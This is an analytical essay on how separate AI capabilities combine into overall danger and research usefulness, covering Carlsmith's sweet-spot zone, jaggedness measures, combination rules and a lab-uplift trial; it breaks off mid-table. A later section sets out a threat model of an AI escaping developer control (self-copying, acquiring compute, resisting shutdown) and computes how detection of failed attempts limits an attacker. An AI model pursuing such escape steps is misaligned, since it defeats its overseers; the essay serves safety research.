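# Weakest-link and additive combination of capabilities in AI danger and research usefulness

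## Capability profiles and the region where AI is useful but manageable

An AI system has many separate capabilities, such as writing software, reasoning about biology, planning over long periods, and judging which research ideas deserve effort. Systems differ in how strong these capabilities are and how evenly they are developed. Both differences affect how much harm a system could do and how much research it could carry out. Some plans for making advanced AI safe have AI do much of the alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AI would do this work during a period when it is good enough to help but still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Whether there is such a period, and how long it lasts, depends on how separate capabilities combine.

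Two hypothetical systems are scored from 0 to 10 on software engineering, biology, long-range planning and research judgement. The even system scores 5 on all four, and the uneven system scores 9, 8, 2 and 1. Both average 5, so the average can't show which is more dangerous.

Under the all-needed rule, a catastrophe takes all four skills, so the weakest skill sets the limit. The even system is then more dangerous, because its lowest score is 5 and the uneven system's is 1. Under the any-one rule, a single skill is enough, as it would be if a 9 in software engineering sufficed to bring down a power grid. The uneven system is then more dangerous, with a highest score of 9 against 5. Under the additive rule, a strength makes up for a weakness at a fixed rate, and the two systems tie.

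Usefulness may depend on a system's skills in a different way than danger does. If danger requires every skill but research requires only one, the system with uneven skills is both safer and more useful than the one with even skills. If the rules are reversed, the uneven system is more dangerous and less useful.

Dominic Coey's *On Jaggedness* (2026) draws a similar distinction between situations where an AI's best performance matters most and those where its worst does. The best matters when one success is enough, as in mathematics, where a single correct proof settles a problem and is easy to check. If one failure can be catastrophic, the worst matters more, as in Coey's example of a chatbot that sets off a psychosis in a user. That harm comes from a weakness, and a better system might avoid it, whereas the danger discussed here is harm that a system becomes able to do as its capabilities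 rise.

### The two thresholds

A capability profile, c = (c₁, …, cₙ), lists a system's levels on several separate capabilities. One rule combines these levels into an overall level of danger, D(c), and the same rule or a different one combines them into an overall level of usefulness, U(c). An AI substantially speeds up the research in question if U(c) is above the usefulness threshold, u. It could cause catastrophe despite the defences in place if D(c) is above the danger threshold, d. The useful-but-manageable region is the set of profiles for which U(c) > u and D(c) < d.

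If the usefulness threshold is 4 and the danger threshold is 7, the even system is inside the region under all three rules because it scores 5 under each. The uneven system is inside only if its danger follows the all-needed or additive rule and its usefulness follows the additive or any-one rule, which is true of four of the nine possible pairings.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a one-dimensional version of this region in his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. He identifies three abilities that protect a civilisation against losing control of its AI: developing new levels of capability safely, tracking and forecasting the risk, and holding development back when safety calls for it. His "AI for AI safety sweet spot" is a zone of capability development where the most advanced AIs are capable enough to improve these abilities radically, provided people can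 draw that capability out, but have no way of disempowering humanity that would succeed with non-trivial probability.

The second condition includes the qualifier "given our countermeasures", so the danger threshold depends on both the AI and the world around it. Carlsmith's candidate countermeasures include better cybersecurity, monitoring for rogue AI activity, and faster diagnostics and disease surveillance against biological attack. Better countermeasures raise the danger threshold and widen the zone, and AI can help build them, so a system inside the zone can help enlarge it. Conversely, if defences lapse, a system can cross the danger threshold without gaining any capability.

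Carlsmith cares about the zone because slowing AI development has significant downsides, and people may be able to do only so much of it. Time gained by slowing down inside the zone can go to large, AI-driven improvements in safety, which is less true of time gained earlier. Slowing down later means working with systems that could disempower humanity and relying on them to choose not to. He doubts his own premise that the capacity for restraint is fixed, though, since early restraint might make later restraint easier.

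The usefulness threshold depends on the task. Carlsmith notes that helping people coordinate might take less capability than doing alignment research. For alignment research, Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes a milestone called the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a term he adapts from the alignment researcher Jan Leike), which is AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. An AI could speed up the research considerably without reaching this milestone, so the milestone is above the usefulness threshold as defined here.

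The zone may not exist. On what Carlsmith calls a "no sweet spot" view, AIs that can help radically can also take over, and he grants in a footnote that the capability to disempower humanity might even arrive first. The zone might also exist but be so narrow that fast progress carries developers straight through it. Carlsmith himself is more hopeful. He thinks AIs able to cause a loss of control would also be able to do alignment research at the level of top human experts, and he points out that rogue AIs would eventually have to solve the alignment problem too.

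That argument is fairly persuasive for an AI that takes power and has to keep it, perhaps by building successors that share its aims. It is much weaker for an AI that does enormous damage with one exceptional skill, because such a system may never need to understand alignment. Which picture of danger is right depends on how capabilities combine, and a single scale of capability can't represent that.

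### Why one dimension is not enough

The single scale comes from a toy model in Carlsmith's preceding essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, which represents the most powerful systems a developer has built so far and the most powerful it could build safely as two points on one line. The aim is to keep the first point below the second. Commenting on *AI for AI safety*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called the single dimension an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. Carlsmith had already acknowledged in a footnote that capability is "extremely multi-dimensional" and said that the model extends naturally, with the aim becoming to avoid unsafe regions of capability space.

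The aim carries over to several capabilities, but some convenient features of the line do not. Any two systems on a line can be ranked, but the even and uneven systems cannot, since each is better than the other at something. On a line, the region exists exactly when the usefulness threshold is below the danger threshold, and a developer who keeps advancing in small steps must pass through it. With several capabilities, developers can take different paths, so one may enter the region while another, who raises different skills first, goes around it. The shape of the region also depends on both combination rules.

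One of Carlsmith's worries, "uneven capability arrival", fits a capability profile better than a single line. The worry is that the skills needed for safety work might come much later than the skills needed to automate the development of more capable AI. On a line, that order would be fixed, but with a profile it depends partly on what developers choose to train. Helen Toner concludes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that people should push AI for alignment research and for defence forward now, so that these end up among the advanced parts of the frontier. She says that if progress were even, it might make sense to wait for better AI.

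### Jaggedness and how to measure it

Jaggedness is how uneven a capability profile is compared with the human pattern of skills. People are uneven too, so an AI that found arithmetic hard and faces easy to recognise, as most people do, would count as smooth. Toner's examples of jaggedness include older models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions correctly but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

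A team at Google DeepMind proposed a way to put a number on this in January 2026. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, first convert the model's score on each task into a distance from the human average:

z = (model's score − human mean) ÷ human standard deviation

They then clip each z at a limit, for instance 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman result cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values across all N tasks:

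J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

The worked example has two tasks, a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual reasoning puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). On the contest, the human mean is 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the mean. On the puzzles, the human mean is 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the mean. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between these two standardized scores.

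| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Morris and colleagues offer the two tasks only to illustrate the method, and two tasks can't do more than that. Google has also superseded both models with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it introduced in October as its strongest system (Koray Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026).

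The drop from 1.50 to 0.91 needs care even as an illustration, because both tests have a maximum score. The contest has fifteen questions, so no model can score above 2.50 on it, and a perfect puzzle score gives 1.57. Gemini 2.5 Pro had about 0.5 left to gain in mathematics and 2.6 in visual reasoning, so almost any large improvement on these tests would have narrowed the gap. A system that made no mistakes on either test would still have an index of 0.47. The baselines also differ, since Morris and colleagues compare the contest scores with those of its entrants, whom they treat as experts, and the puzzle scores with those of people more generally.

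J has deeper problems as a measure of danger or usefulness. A system that is equally far above people at everything has a J of 0, and so does one that is equally far below them, as Morris and colleagues point out. J also stays the same if the peaks and valleys are swapped, so a system that is excellent at virology and poor at poetry can have the same J as one that is excellent at poetry and poor at virology. Clipping also hides how far the highest peak rises above 3, which matters a great deal under the any-one rule, where a single strength is enough for catastrophe.

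Anyone making a capability profile has to decide what to list. Morris and colleagues describe three options: cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks for which people actually use AI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used the first option to score GPT-5, an OpenAI model since overtaken, on ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-5 scored 57 in total, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 0 for storing new long-term memories. They warn that such a total can hide a failure that holds back everything else. For example, a system with 90 points and a 0 for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

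*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fares Fourati, 2025) shows how much the combination rule matters for a real profile, using GPT-5's scores. Their ordinary average was 58. The geometric mean, which is pulled down more by low scores, was 16, and the harmonic mean, which is pulled down further still, was 0. The geometric mean would also have been 0 if Fourati had not replaced a score of zero with a tiny positive number.

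Measured profiles of this sort are still rough. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure in which a system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education do the same unpublished tasks across ten mental faculties. The profile records the share of people the system beats on each faculty. The paper's example profiles are hypothetical, and it finds large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing the limits of one's own thinking). Some of these faculties look important both for research and for carrying out a long, dangerous plan. The paper also recommends testing the whole system, including its tools, so the same model can have one profile with a search engine or a calculator and another without.

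### Two meanings of "additive"

"Additive" can refer to two different rules. It can mean that strengths and weaknesses are summed or averaged, as Fourati uses it. People also sometimes call danger additive when they mean that each strong capability is another way for things to go wrong, regardless of the other capabilities. That second idea is the any-one rule, and from here on "additive" refers only to the sum or average.

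The right precautions depend on which rule holds. If danger is the average of the capability scores and the threshold is 7, the uneven system is safe at 5, but raising its planning and research judgement to 6 each would bring the average to 7.25 and make it dangerous. Under the any-one rule, the system is already dangerous, and weakening its planning or judgement would not change that. Its developer would have to reduce both software engineering, now at 9, and biology, now at 8, to below 7.

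## Four rules for combining capabilities into one level

For capability levels x₁, …, xₙ, the all-needed rule takes the minimum, the additive rule takes the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and the any-one rule takes the maximum. A fourth rule, the product x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ, is a softer form of the all-needed rule. The product is zero if any capability is zero, but otherwise raising any capability, even the strongest, increases it.

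The rules differ most clearly in how much a small improvement raises the combined level. Suppose a system has capability levels of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its developer can add 0.1 to either the weakest capability or one of the two strongest.

| Rule | Result now | Gain from raising the weakest | Gain from raising one of the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
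| Product | 0.243 | 0.081 | 0.027 |
| Sum with weights of 1/3 | 0.7 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

Under the minimum, raising the weakest capability raises the combined level by the same amount until that capability catches up with the next weakest. After that, the developer has to raise both to increase the combined level further. Under the maximum, raising the weakest capability adds nothing until it overtakes the strongest. Under the weighted sum, each extra unit of a capability adds that capability's weight to the combined level, whatever the current levels are.

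Under the product rule, an extra unit of one capability raises the combined level by the product of all the others. Here that increase is 0.81 for the weakest capability and 0.27 for either of the strong ones. It is three times as large for the weakest because its level is a third of theirs.

The product also shrinks as the list of capabilities grows. Three capabilities at 0.7 multiply to 0.34, and ten multiply to 0.03. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product, is 0.7 in both cases. For a fixed list of capabilities, the product and the geometric mean rank systems in the same order.

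### The power mean

One formula links the minimum, the geometric mean, the ordinary average and the maximum:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ xᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

This is the power mean, and the exponent p sets how much a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so mathematicians define the mean there as its limit, which is the geometric mean. The result approaches the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as p rises towards infinity.

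| Exponent p | Result for (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) | Result for (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| −10 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 1 (average) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| ∞ (maximum) | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The extremes work this way because one term dominates the sum when the exponent is large, whether positive or negative. At p = −10, the level of 0.3 contributes about 169,000 to the sum and each 0.9 contributes about 3, so the weakest capability almost entirely determines the result.

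If a system's capabilities are all at the same level, its combined level is the same for every exponent p. With a threshold of 0.65, the system with three levels of 0.7 is above the threshold whatever p is, while the uneven system is above it under the ordinary average but below it under the geometric mean. The choice of exponent therefore matters only for uneven systems, and it matters more the more uneven they are.

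The exponent also determines how much improving each capability raises the combined level. An extra unit of the weakest capability raises it (strongest ÷ weakest)^(1−p) times as much as an extra unit of the strongest. For the uneven profile, that is 9 times as much at p = −1, 3 times at p = 0, the same at p = 1 and a third as much at p = 2.

### What unevenness costs

When the levels are fairly close together, a simple approximation gives the effect of unevenness. Let m be the mean of the levels and v their variance, and write each level as m(1 + eᵢ), so that eᵢ is its proportional distance from the mean. The eᵢ average to zero and their squares average to v/m². For small e, (1 + e)ᵖ is close to 1 + pe + p(p − 1)e²/2. Averaging over the capabilities removes the middle term:

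(1/n) Σ xᵢᵖ ≈ mᵖ [1 + p(p − 1)v/(2m²)]

Raising this to the power 1/p turns mᵖ back into m and divides the small correction by p, which leaves:

M_p ≈ m + (p − 1)v/(2m)

Unevenness lowers the result when p is below 1 and raises it when p is above 1, by an amount proportional to the variance. *Tipping points in fitness landscape of heterogeneous populations* (2024) uses logarithms to derive the case p = 0, and *Optimal prediction of positive-valued spatial processes* (2024) uses a similar second-order expansion for a general exponent.

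For levels of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the approximate and exact geometric means are both 0.695. The approximation is less accurate for levels of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which have a variance of 0.08. It gives a geometric mean of 0.64, but the true value is 0.62, and a harmonic mean of 0.59, but the true value is 0.54. At p = −10 it gives 0.07 and the true value is 0.33, so the approximation is not useful for rules close to the minimum.

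The approximation also ignores whether the unevenness comes from one very strong capability or one very weak one. A very weak capability lowers the geometric mean more, even when the mean and variance are the same. For example, the profiles (0.3, 0.3, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) have the same mean and variance, so the approximation gives 0.42 for both, but their true geometric means are 0.43 and 0.37.

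Economists use the same property to measure inequality. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains that a general mean with an exponent above 1 gives more weight to high incomes and is higher than the ordinary mean when incomes are unequal. It also describes a measure due to Atkinson, the gap between the arithmetic and geometric means as a share of the arithmetic mean. For (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) that share is 11%, so if the level is the geometric mean of the capabilities, this system's level is 11% lower than that of a system with equal capabilities and the same average.

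### O-rings, weakest links and best shots

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the product to describe work in which a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin the result. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one type, the O-rings, malfunctioned in cold weather. In the model, a worker's skill q is the expected share of the result's value that remains after that worker's task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of losing all the value or a certain loss of 5%. Expected output is proportional to the product of all the q's, so small differences in skill compound. With ten tasks, workers at 0.95 preserve 60% of the value on average, and workers at 0.90 preserve 35%.

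In Kremer's model, quantity can't substitute for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. Each worker's skill is also more valuable when the other workers are better, so firms with good workers bid the most for other good workers, and people of similar skill end up working together. Among power means, a capability becomes more valuable as the others rise only when p is below 1. At p = 1 its value doesn't depend on the others, and when p is above 1 its value falls as they rise.

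The product rule depends on Kremer's assumption that different workers make mistakes independently. That may not hold for the skills of a single AI system, which could all fail on the same hard cases. If the levels 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 are chances of success, the chance that all three steps succeed is 24% if failures are independent and 30%, the same as the minimum, if they overlap as much as possible. So a process that needs every step can follow either the product rule or the minimum rule, depending on how much the failures overlap.

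Kremer also considers work done in stages, where people can catch a mistake before putting more work into a defective item. A mistake at a later stage ruins a more valuable item, so the best workers go to the last stages, as when Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and he painted the face and hands. Simply multiplying skill levels together misses this effect because the result is the same in any order.

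The names "weakest-link" and "best-shot" come from work on public goods, which everyone in a community shares. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually added up people's contributions, although other rules matter in practice. The weakest-link rule takes the minimum contribution, and applies when each person can hold back the total, as when each is responsible for one link of a chain. The best-shot rule takes the maximum, and applies when any one person's effort might win a single overwhelmingly important prize. Hirshleifer found that, compared with simple addition, communities underprovide public goods less under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule.

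Under the weakest-link rule, neither of two people gains by contributing more than the other, so each matches the other's contribution up to the most they would want to give. Hirshleifer's rules apply to capability profiles, but the results about incentives don't, because an AI's capabilities don't choose how much to contribute. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* uses similar ideas to study why some countries are so much richer than others.

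In a correction two years later, Hirshleifer (1985) gave another way to move between the minimum and the sum. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and weights each rank. Equal weights give the sum, and all the weight on the smallest gives the minimum. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the profile (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) comes to 0.6. If the weakest level falls to zero, this rule gives 0.45, while the geometric mean drops to zero. Ranked weights therefore suit a task that a missing skill makes much harder but not impossible.

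### Evidence from test answers

Researchers who study mental tests have long had to decide whether a strong skill can make up for a weak one. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, compare the two standard answers within item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate skill and difficulty from test results. Both use the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a probability. For two skills z₁ and z₂, the chance of a correct answer is:

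- compensatory: σ(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + b)
- non-compensatory: σ(a₁(z₁ − b₁)) × σ(a₂(z₂ − b₂))

Here the a's set how much each skill matters and the b's set the difficulty. The compensatory model adds the skills before converting the total into a probability, while the non-compensatory model multiplies a separate probability for each skill. The equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x fits the non-compensatory model, because a student must understand both fractions and equations to solve it.

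"Compensatory" has the same two meanings as "additive". Some testing researchers use it when any one skill is enough. *International Comparative Study of Statistics Learning Trajectories Based on PISA Data* gives the example of insomnia, which either anxiety or depression can cause. Under this any-one rule, unlike in a sum, two moderate levels can't add up to a high one.

It can be hard to tell from test results whether skills add (a compensatory model) or multiply (a non-compensatory one). Tamano and colleagues review earlier studies that simulated answers from the non-compensatory model and fitted both models to them. The results were very similar on average, especially when the skills were closely correlated, but the compensatory model substantially underestimated the stronger skill of learners who were strong in only one. Under that model, one strong skill should produce many correct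 answers, so when these learners fail for lack of the other skill, the estimate of their strong skill drops. Tamano and colleagues explain this mathematically and also find a slight overestimate for learners who are about average at both skills. An evaluator who assumed that an AI's skills add up could likewise underestimate its strongest capability.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compared additive and multiplicative combinations of skills in language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds and three ways of prompting. Assuming a single planning skill, the error in predicting held-out answers was 0.357. Adding a second skill lowered the error only to 0.353 when the skills were added together, but to 0.325 when they were multiplied. One skill was working out which actions are possible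 and what they immediately do, and the other was working out which situations can ever be reached. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first much more than the second.

That is good evidence that multiplying the two skills describes these planning answers better than adding them, although accuracy rose only slightly, from 84.7% to 86.1%. Huang and colleagues didn't fit a model in which either skill alone was enough.

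The rule can also vary between questions. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated 100 skills for 3,811 language models and gave two example questions. One, about people trading books, requires tracking both a sequence of events and who holds what. The other involves writing under a word limit and adapting dialogue into Urdu.

| Question | Both skills | First skill only | Second skill only | Neither |
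|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book trading | 74% | 33% | 22% | 10% |
| Word limit and Urdu | 93% | 97% | 42% | 12% |

The table shows the share of models that answered correctly. Under the compensatory model, the other three book-trading figures would imply about 56% for models with both skills, well below the actual 74%. Some of the difference may be because models with both skills are better in general. Arda and colleagues describe the second question as one where either skill is enough, but 42% is far from 97%. Success seems to depend almost entirely on keeping to a word count, which looks more like a sum with very unequal weights.

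### Fourati's range of exponents

Since nobody knows the right exponent for general intelligence, Fourati proposes averaging the power mean over every exponent from −1 to 1:

score = ½ ∫ M_p dp, for p from −1 to 1

Fourati leaves out the pure minimum because it changes only when the lowest score improves. The table gives the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 as percentages, using the ten ability scores from Hendrycks and colleagues.

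| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Score over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

A single zero greatly lowers this measure. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero would average 90 but score a little under 40 over the range of exponents, because a zero brings the result close to zero at negative exponents. The score also depends on the tiny number that Fourati substitutes for zero. Making that number ten times larger would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16 to about 20 without any change in the model. A modest real improvement in the weakest ability has a much larger effect. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 30, a case Fourati simulates, its average would rise only from 58 to 61, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

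The ten abilities are themselves averages of narrower skills, so a rule is also needed for combining the skills within each ability. GPT-5 scored 70 for on-the-spot reasoning as a weighted average. Fourati recalculated this as a weighted geometric mean and got 19, because the model had scored 0 on one of the five component skills, adapting to changed rules. If skills are averaged within each ability, strengths offset some of the weaknesses before a strict rule is applied between abilities.

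Fourati also applied the measure to 17 benchmarks, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67. Its ordinary average was 72 and its harmonic mean was 61. GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, had an ordinary average of 58 but a harmonic mean of only 11, mainly because it scored 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems.

### The scale objection

GPT-5.1's 1% mostly reflects how hard the problems were. Even Gemini 3 Pro solved only 23% of them, and GPT-5.1 got 94% on the AIME 2025 contest, so the 1% doesn't show that it was bad at mathematics. A harmonic mean still treats the 1% as a crippling weakness. This illustrates a general objection to combining capabilities, that the scores may not be on the same scale.

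Putting every score between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the range of the numbers but not what a difference means (Reynolds, 2026, *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*). A change of 0.10 in benchmark accuracy isn't equivalent to a change of 0.10 in the chance that a piece of work contains a defect.

Rescaling can even change which capability is weakest. Suppose a system solves 40% of a set of olympiad problems and completes 80% of a set of routine office tasks. Mathematics is the weakest link by raw score. But compared with people, 40% on the olympiad problems might beat nearly everyone, while 80% on the office tasks might be worse than the average clerk, in which case office work is the weakest link. The choice of scale therefore changes which skills a developer would train to remove the bottleneck, and which skills an evaluator would watch when relying on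 the weakest one to keep the system safe.

The rules are not all equally fragile:

- The minimum and maximum rank systems the same way if one increasing transformation applies to every capability, but not if each capability gets its own.
- A weighted sum allows each capability its own unit, provided that the weights change to match, because the weights act as exchange rates. Stretching one part of a scale more than another can change the ranking.
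- A product also allows each capability its own unit, but it needs a meaningful zero. Profiles of (2, 8) and (4, 5) have products of 16 and 20. Adding 10 to the first capability in both makes them 96 and 70, which reverses the order.

Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index uses human baselines to provide a common scale, but the result depends on who is in the comparison group. Test models that estimate skill from a particular group's answers have the same problem. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to avoid it by using scales that don't depend on a population.

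Even with a good common scale, large changes can cancel out in the sum. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, with 32 comparisons across models and benchmarks. The median net change in score was under 1 percentage point, but in the median comparison, scores on individual questions moved by an average of nearly 7 points.

### Thresholds for each capability

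Scoring each capability as pass or fail partly answers the scale objection. For each capability, an evaluator sets the level the task requires and records 1 if the system reaches it and 0 if it doesn't. Any increasing change of scale keeps the system's level and the required level in the same order, so the scores don't change. The evaluator also doesn't have to decide whether 0.4 in mathematics is more or less than 0.8 in office work.

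When each answer is either 0 (no) or 1 (yes), the minimum and the product are the same, and both equal 1 only if every answer is yes. The maximum can be written as 1 − (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂)…(1 − yₙ), where the y's are the answers, and it equals 1 if at least one answer is yes. *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method for Small-Scale Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* gives the product and this formula as the baseline models for tests that treat each skill as either mastered or not. Instead of adding up scores, an evaluator can count the yeses and require a certain number of them. Counting needs no common unit, but it treats every skill as equally important.

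Thresholds suit tasks where some failures are disqualifying. In Reynolds's hypothetical example, a law firm uses AI to draft memos and allows a serious defect in no more than 3% of them after review. It also refuses to approve any use in which a reviewed memo still has a citation that can't be traced to a source, however good the rest of the work is. Reynolds points out that this refusal is a value judgement about which errors other gains can make up for, and that measurement alone can't settle it.

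A yes-or-no answer also loses information. A system just below the line gets the same answer as one that can't do the task at all, so steady progress towards a dangerous level may not show until the system crosses it. The evidence may not support either answer when a system is close to the line. In one test in Reynolds's example, 2 of 200 reviewed memos have serious defects, which is well under 3%, but the upper confidence bound is 3.11%, so the firm has to call the result unresolved. Reynolds also notes that pass-or-fail labels in safety evaluations can hide whether a failure came from a lack of capability, an unclear policy, conflicting instructions or an inconsistent judge. The cause matters when assessing danger, because a system that failed only because its instructions conflicted might succeed with better ones.

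Fixed thresholds also work only if the required level of one capability doesn't depend on the others. A system that writes and tests code quickly might get by with weaker planning, because it can try many approaches and drop the ones that fail. The planning threshold would then fall as coding improved, and an evaluator who kept it fixed could wrongly conclude that the system couldn't do the task.

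## Danger that needs every capability in a chain

A catastrophe that an AI deliberately caused, or helped a person cause, would usually take many steps in different fields. To escape its developer's control, for example, an AI would have to copy itself elsewhere, get computing power, pay for it, and keep the copies running while people tried to shut them down. An attack with a biological weapon would take planning, materials, laboratory work and a way to avoid notice. If the AI can't do one of these steps, and nobody else does it, its other strengths don't help.

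Morris and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI systems with uneven, or "jagged", capabilities, and present their view as their own opinion, not Google DeepMind's policy. A highly jagged AI may be too specialized to carry out complex plans across several domains, so it would still need people to fill its gaps. They think it is arguably less likely than a smooth system to escape human control, partly because people would probably oversee it more closely. This argument applies only to an AI acting alone. They also think jaggedness could raise the risk of misuse and accidents, for instance if a system were superhuman at science but too unaware of context to foresee the consequences of its actions.

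AI companies' safety frameworks mostly look for spikes, such as a sharp rise in hacking ability. Morris and colleagues would also track the floor, the general level that a system reaches even where it is weak. They argue that complex catastrophic actions rarely rely on one narrow skill, because such actions combine reasoning, coding and knowledge of a field. A rising floor may therefore mean that a model is becoming able to carry out complex plans. They also expect a higher floor to make dangerous spikes more likely, since specialised abilities have more to build on. They offer no measurements for these claims and call for empirical research on how jaggedness relates to real risks.

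### Multiplying the stages

If each stage's chance of success assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, the plan's chance of success is the product of those chances, as in Kremer's O-ring model. A plan with ten stages at 90% each succeeds 35% of the time. If one stage has only a 10% chance, the plan can't succeed more than 10% of the time, and with the other nine at 90%, it succeeds 4% of the time. Coey describes autonomy in the same way. Roughly, an AI has little autonomy if its success rate on any task in the sequence is low compared with people's.

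Long chains need very reliable stages:

| Chance of success at each stage | Ten stages | 32 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 0.001% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

Retries change these figures a great deal. With a 10% chance per try, an attacker who makes 20 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%. That assumes a failed try doesn't end the campaign, either by destroying something the attacker can't replace or by alerting someone who can stop it. If each try succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the campaign with probability h, the chance of success within n tries is:

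p(1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − h)

For 20 tries at 10% each, this gives:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

Detecting failed attempts therefore protects well against an unreliable attacker but does little against a reliable one. An AI that succeeds on 90% of tries would still eventually succeed 95% of the time if half of its failures were detected and ended the campaign.

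The attempts also have to be independent. An AI with an average success rate of 10% might always succeed against one target in ten and never against the others. Repeating the attack on the same target would then gain nothing, and the attacker would have to try new targets.

Retrying a failed stage works better than restarting the whole plan. If a plan has ten stages and each succeeds 90% of the time, two tries at the whole plan give a 58% chance of success. Allowing two tries at each stage raises each stage's chance to 99% and the plan's to 90%. To retry a stage, the AI has to notice that it failed and be able to go back to it. Failures often show up immediately in software but may take days to show up in a laboratory experiment.

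### A chain in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested a chain of physical laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the models ran without safety filters.

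Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. In cell culture alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of 22 smaller steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

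A chain would produce this pattern if AI helped mainly with one stage. Raising the success rate for cell culture from 55.3% to 68.8% is an improvement of about a quarter. If nothing else changed, completion of the whole sequence would also rise by about a quarter, from 6.6% to 8.2%, or about one extra person in a group of 77. The trial was too small to detect that. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI didn't help, but much better evidence that novices find the whole sequence very hard.

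Tests of single skills had given a different impression. In a post for the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers recalls that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The researcher warns that trials may understate what a model can do, since participants may be slow to learn to use it and outsiders may need months to build good tools around it. But a real project would involve a longer chain than the trial, in which Hong and colleagues didn't make participants obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project.

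The models in the trial are now several generations old, and some of what looked like a lack of manual skill was the result of bad advice. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, reviewed the AI group's notebooks and conversations from the cloning task.

| Stage reached | People | Share of those at the previous stage |
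|---|---|---|
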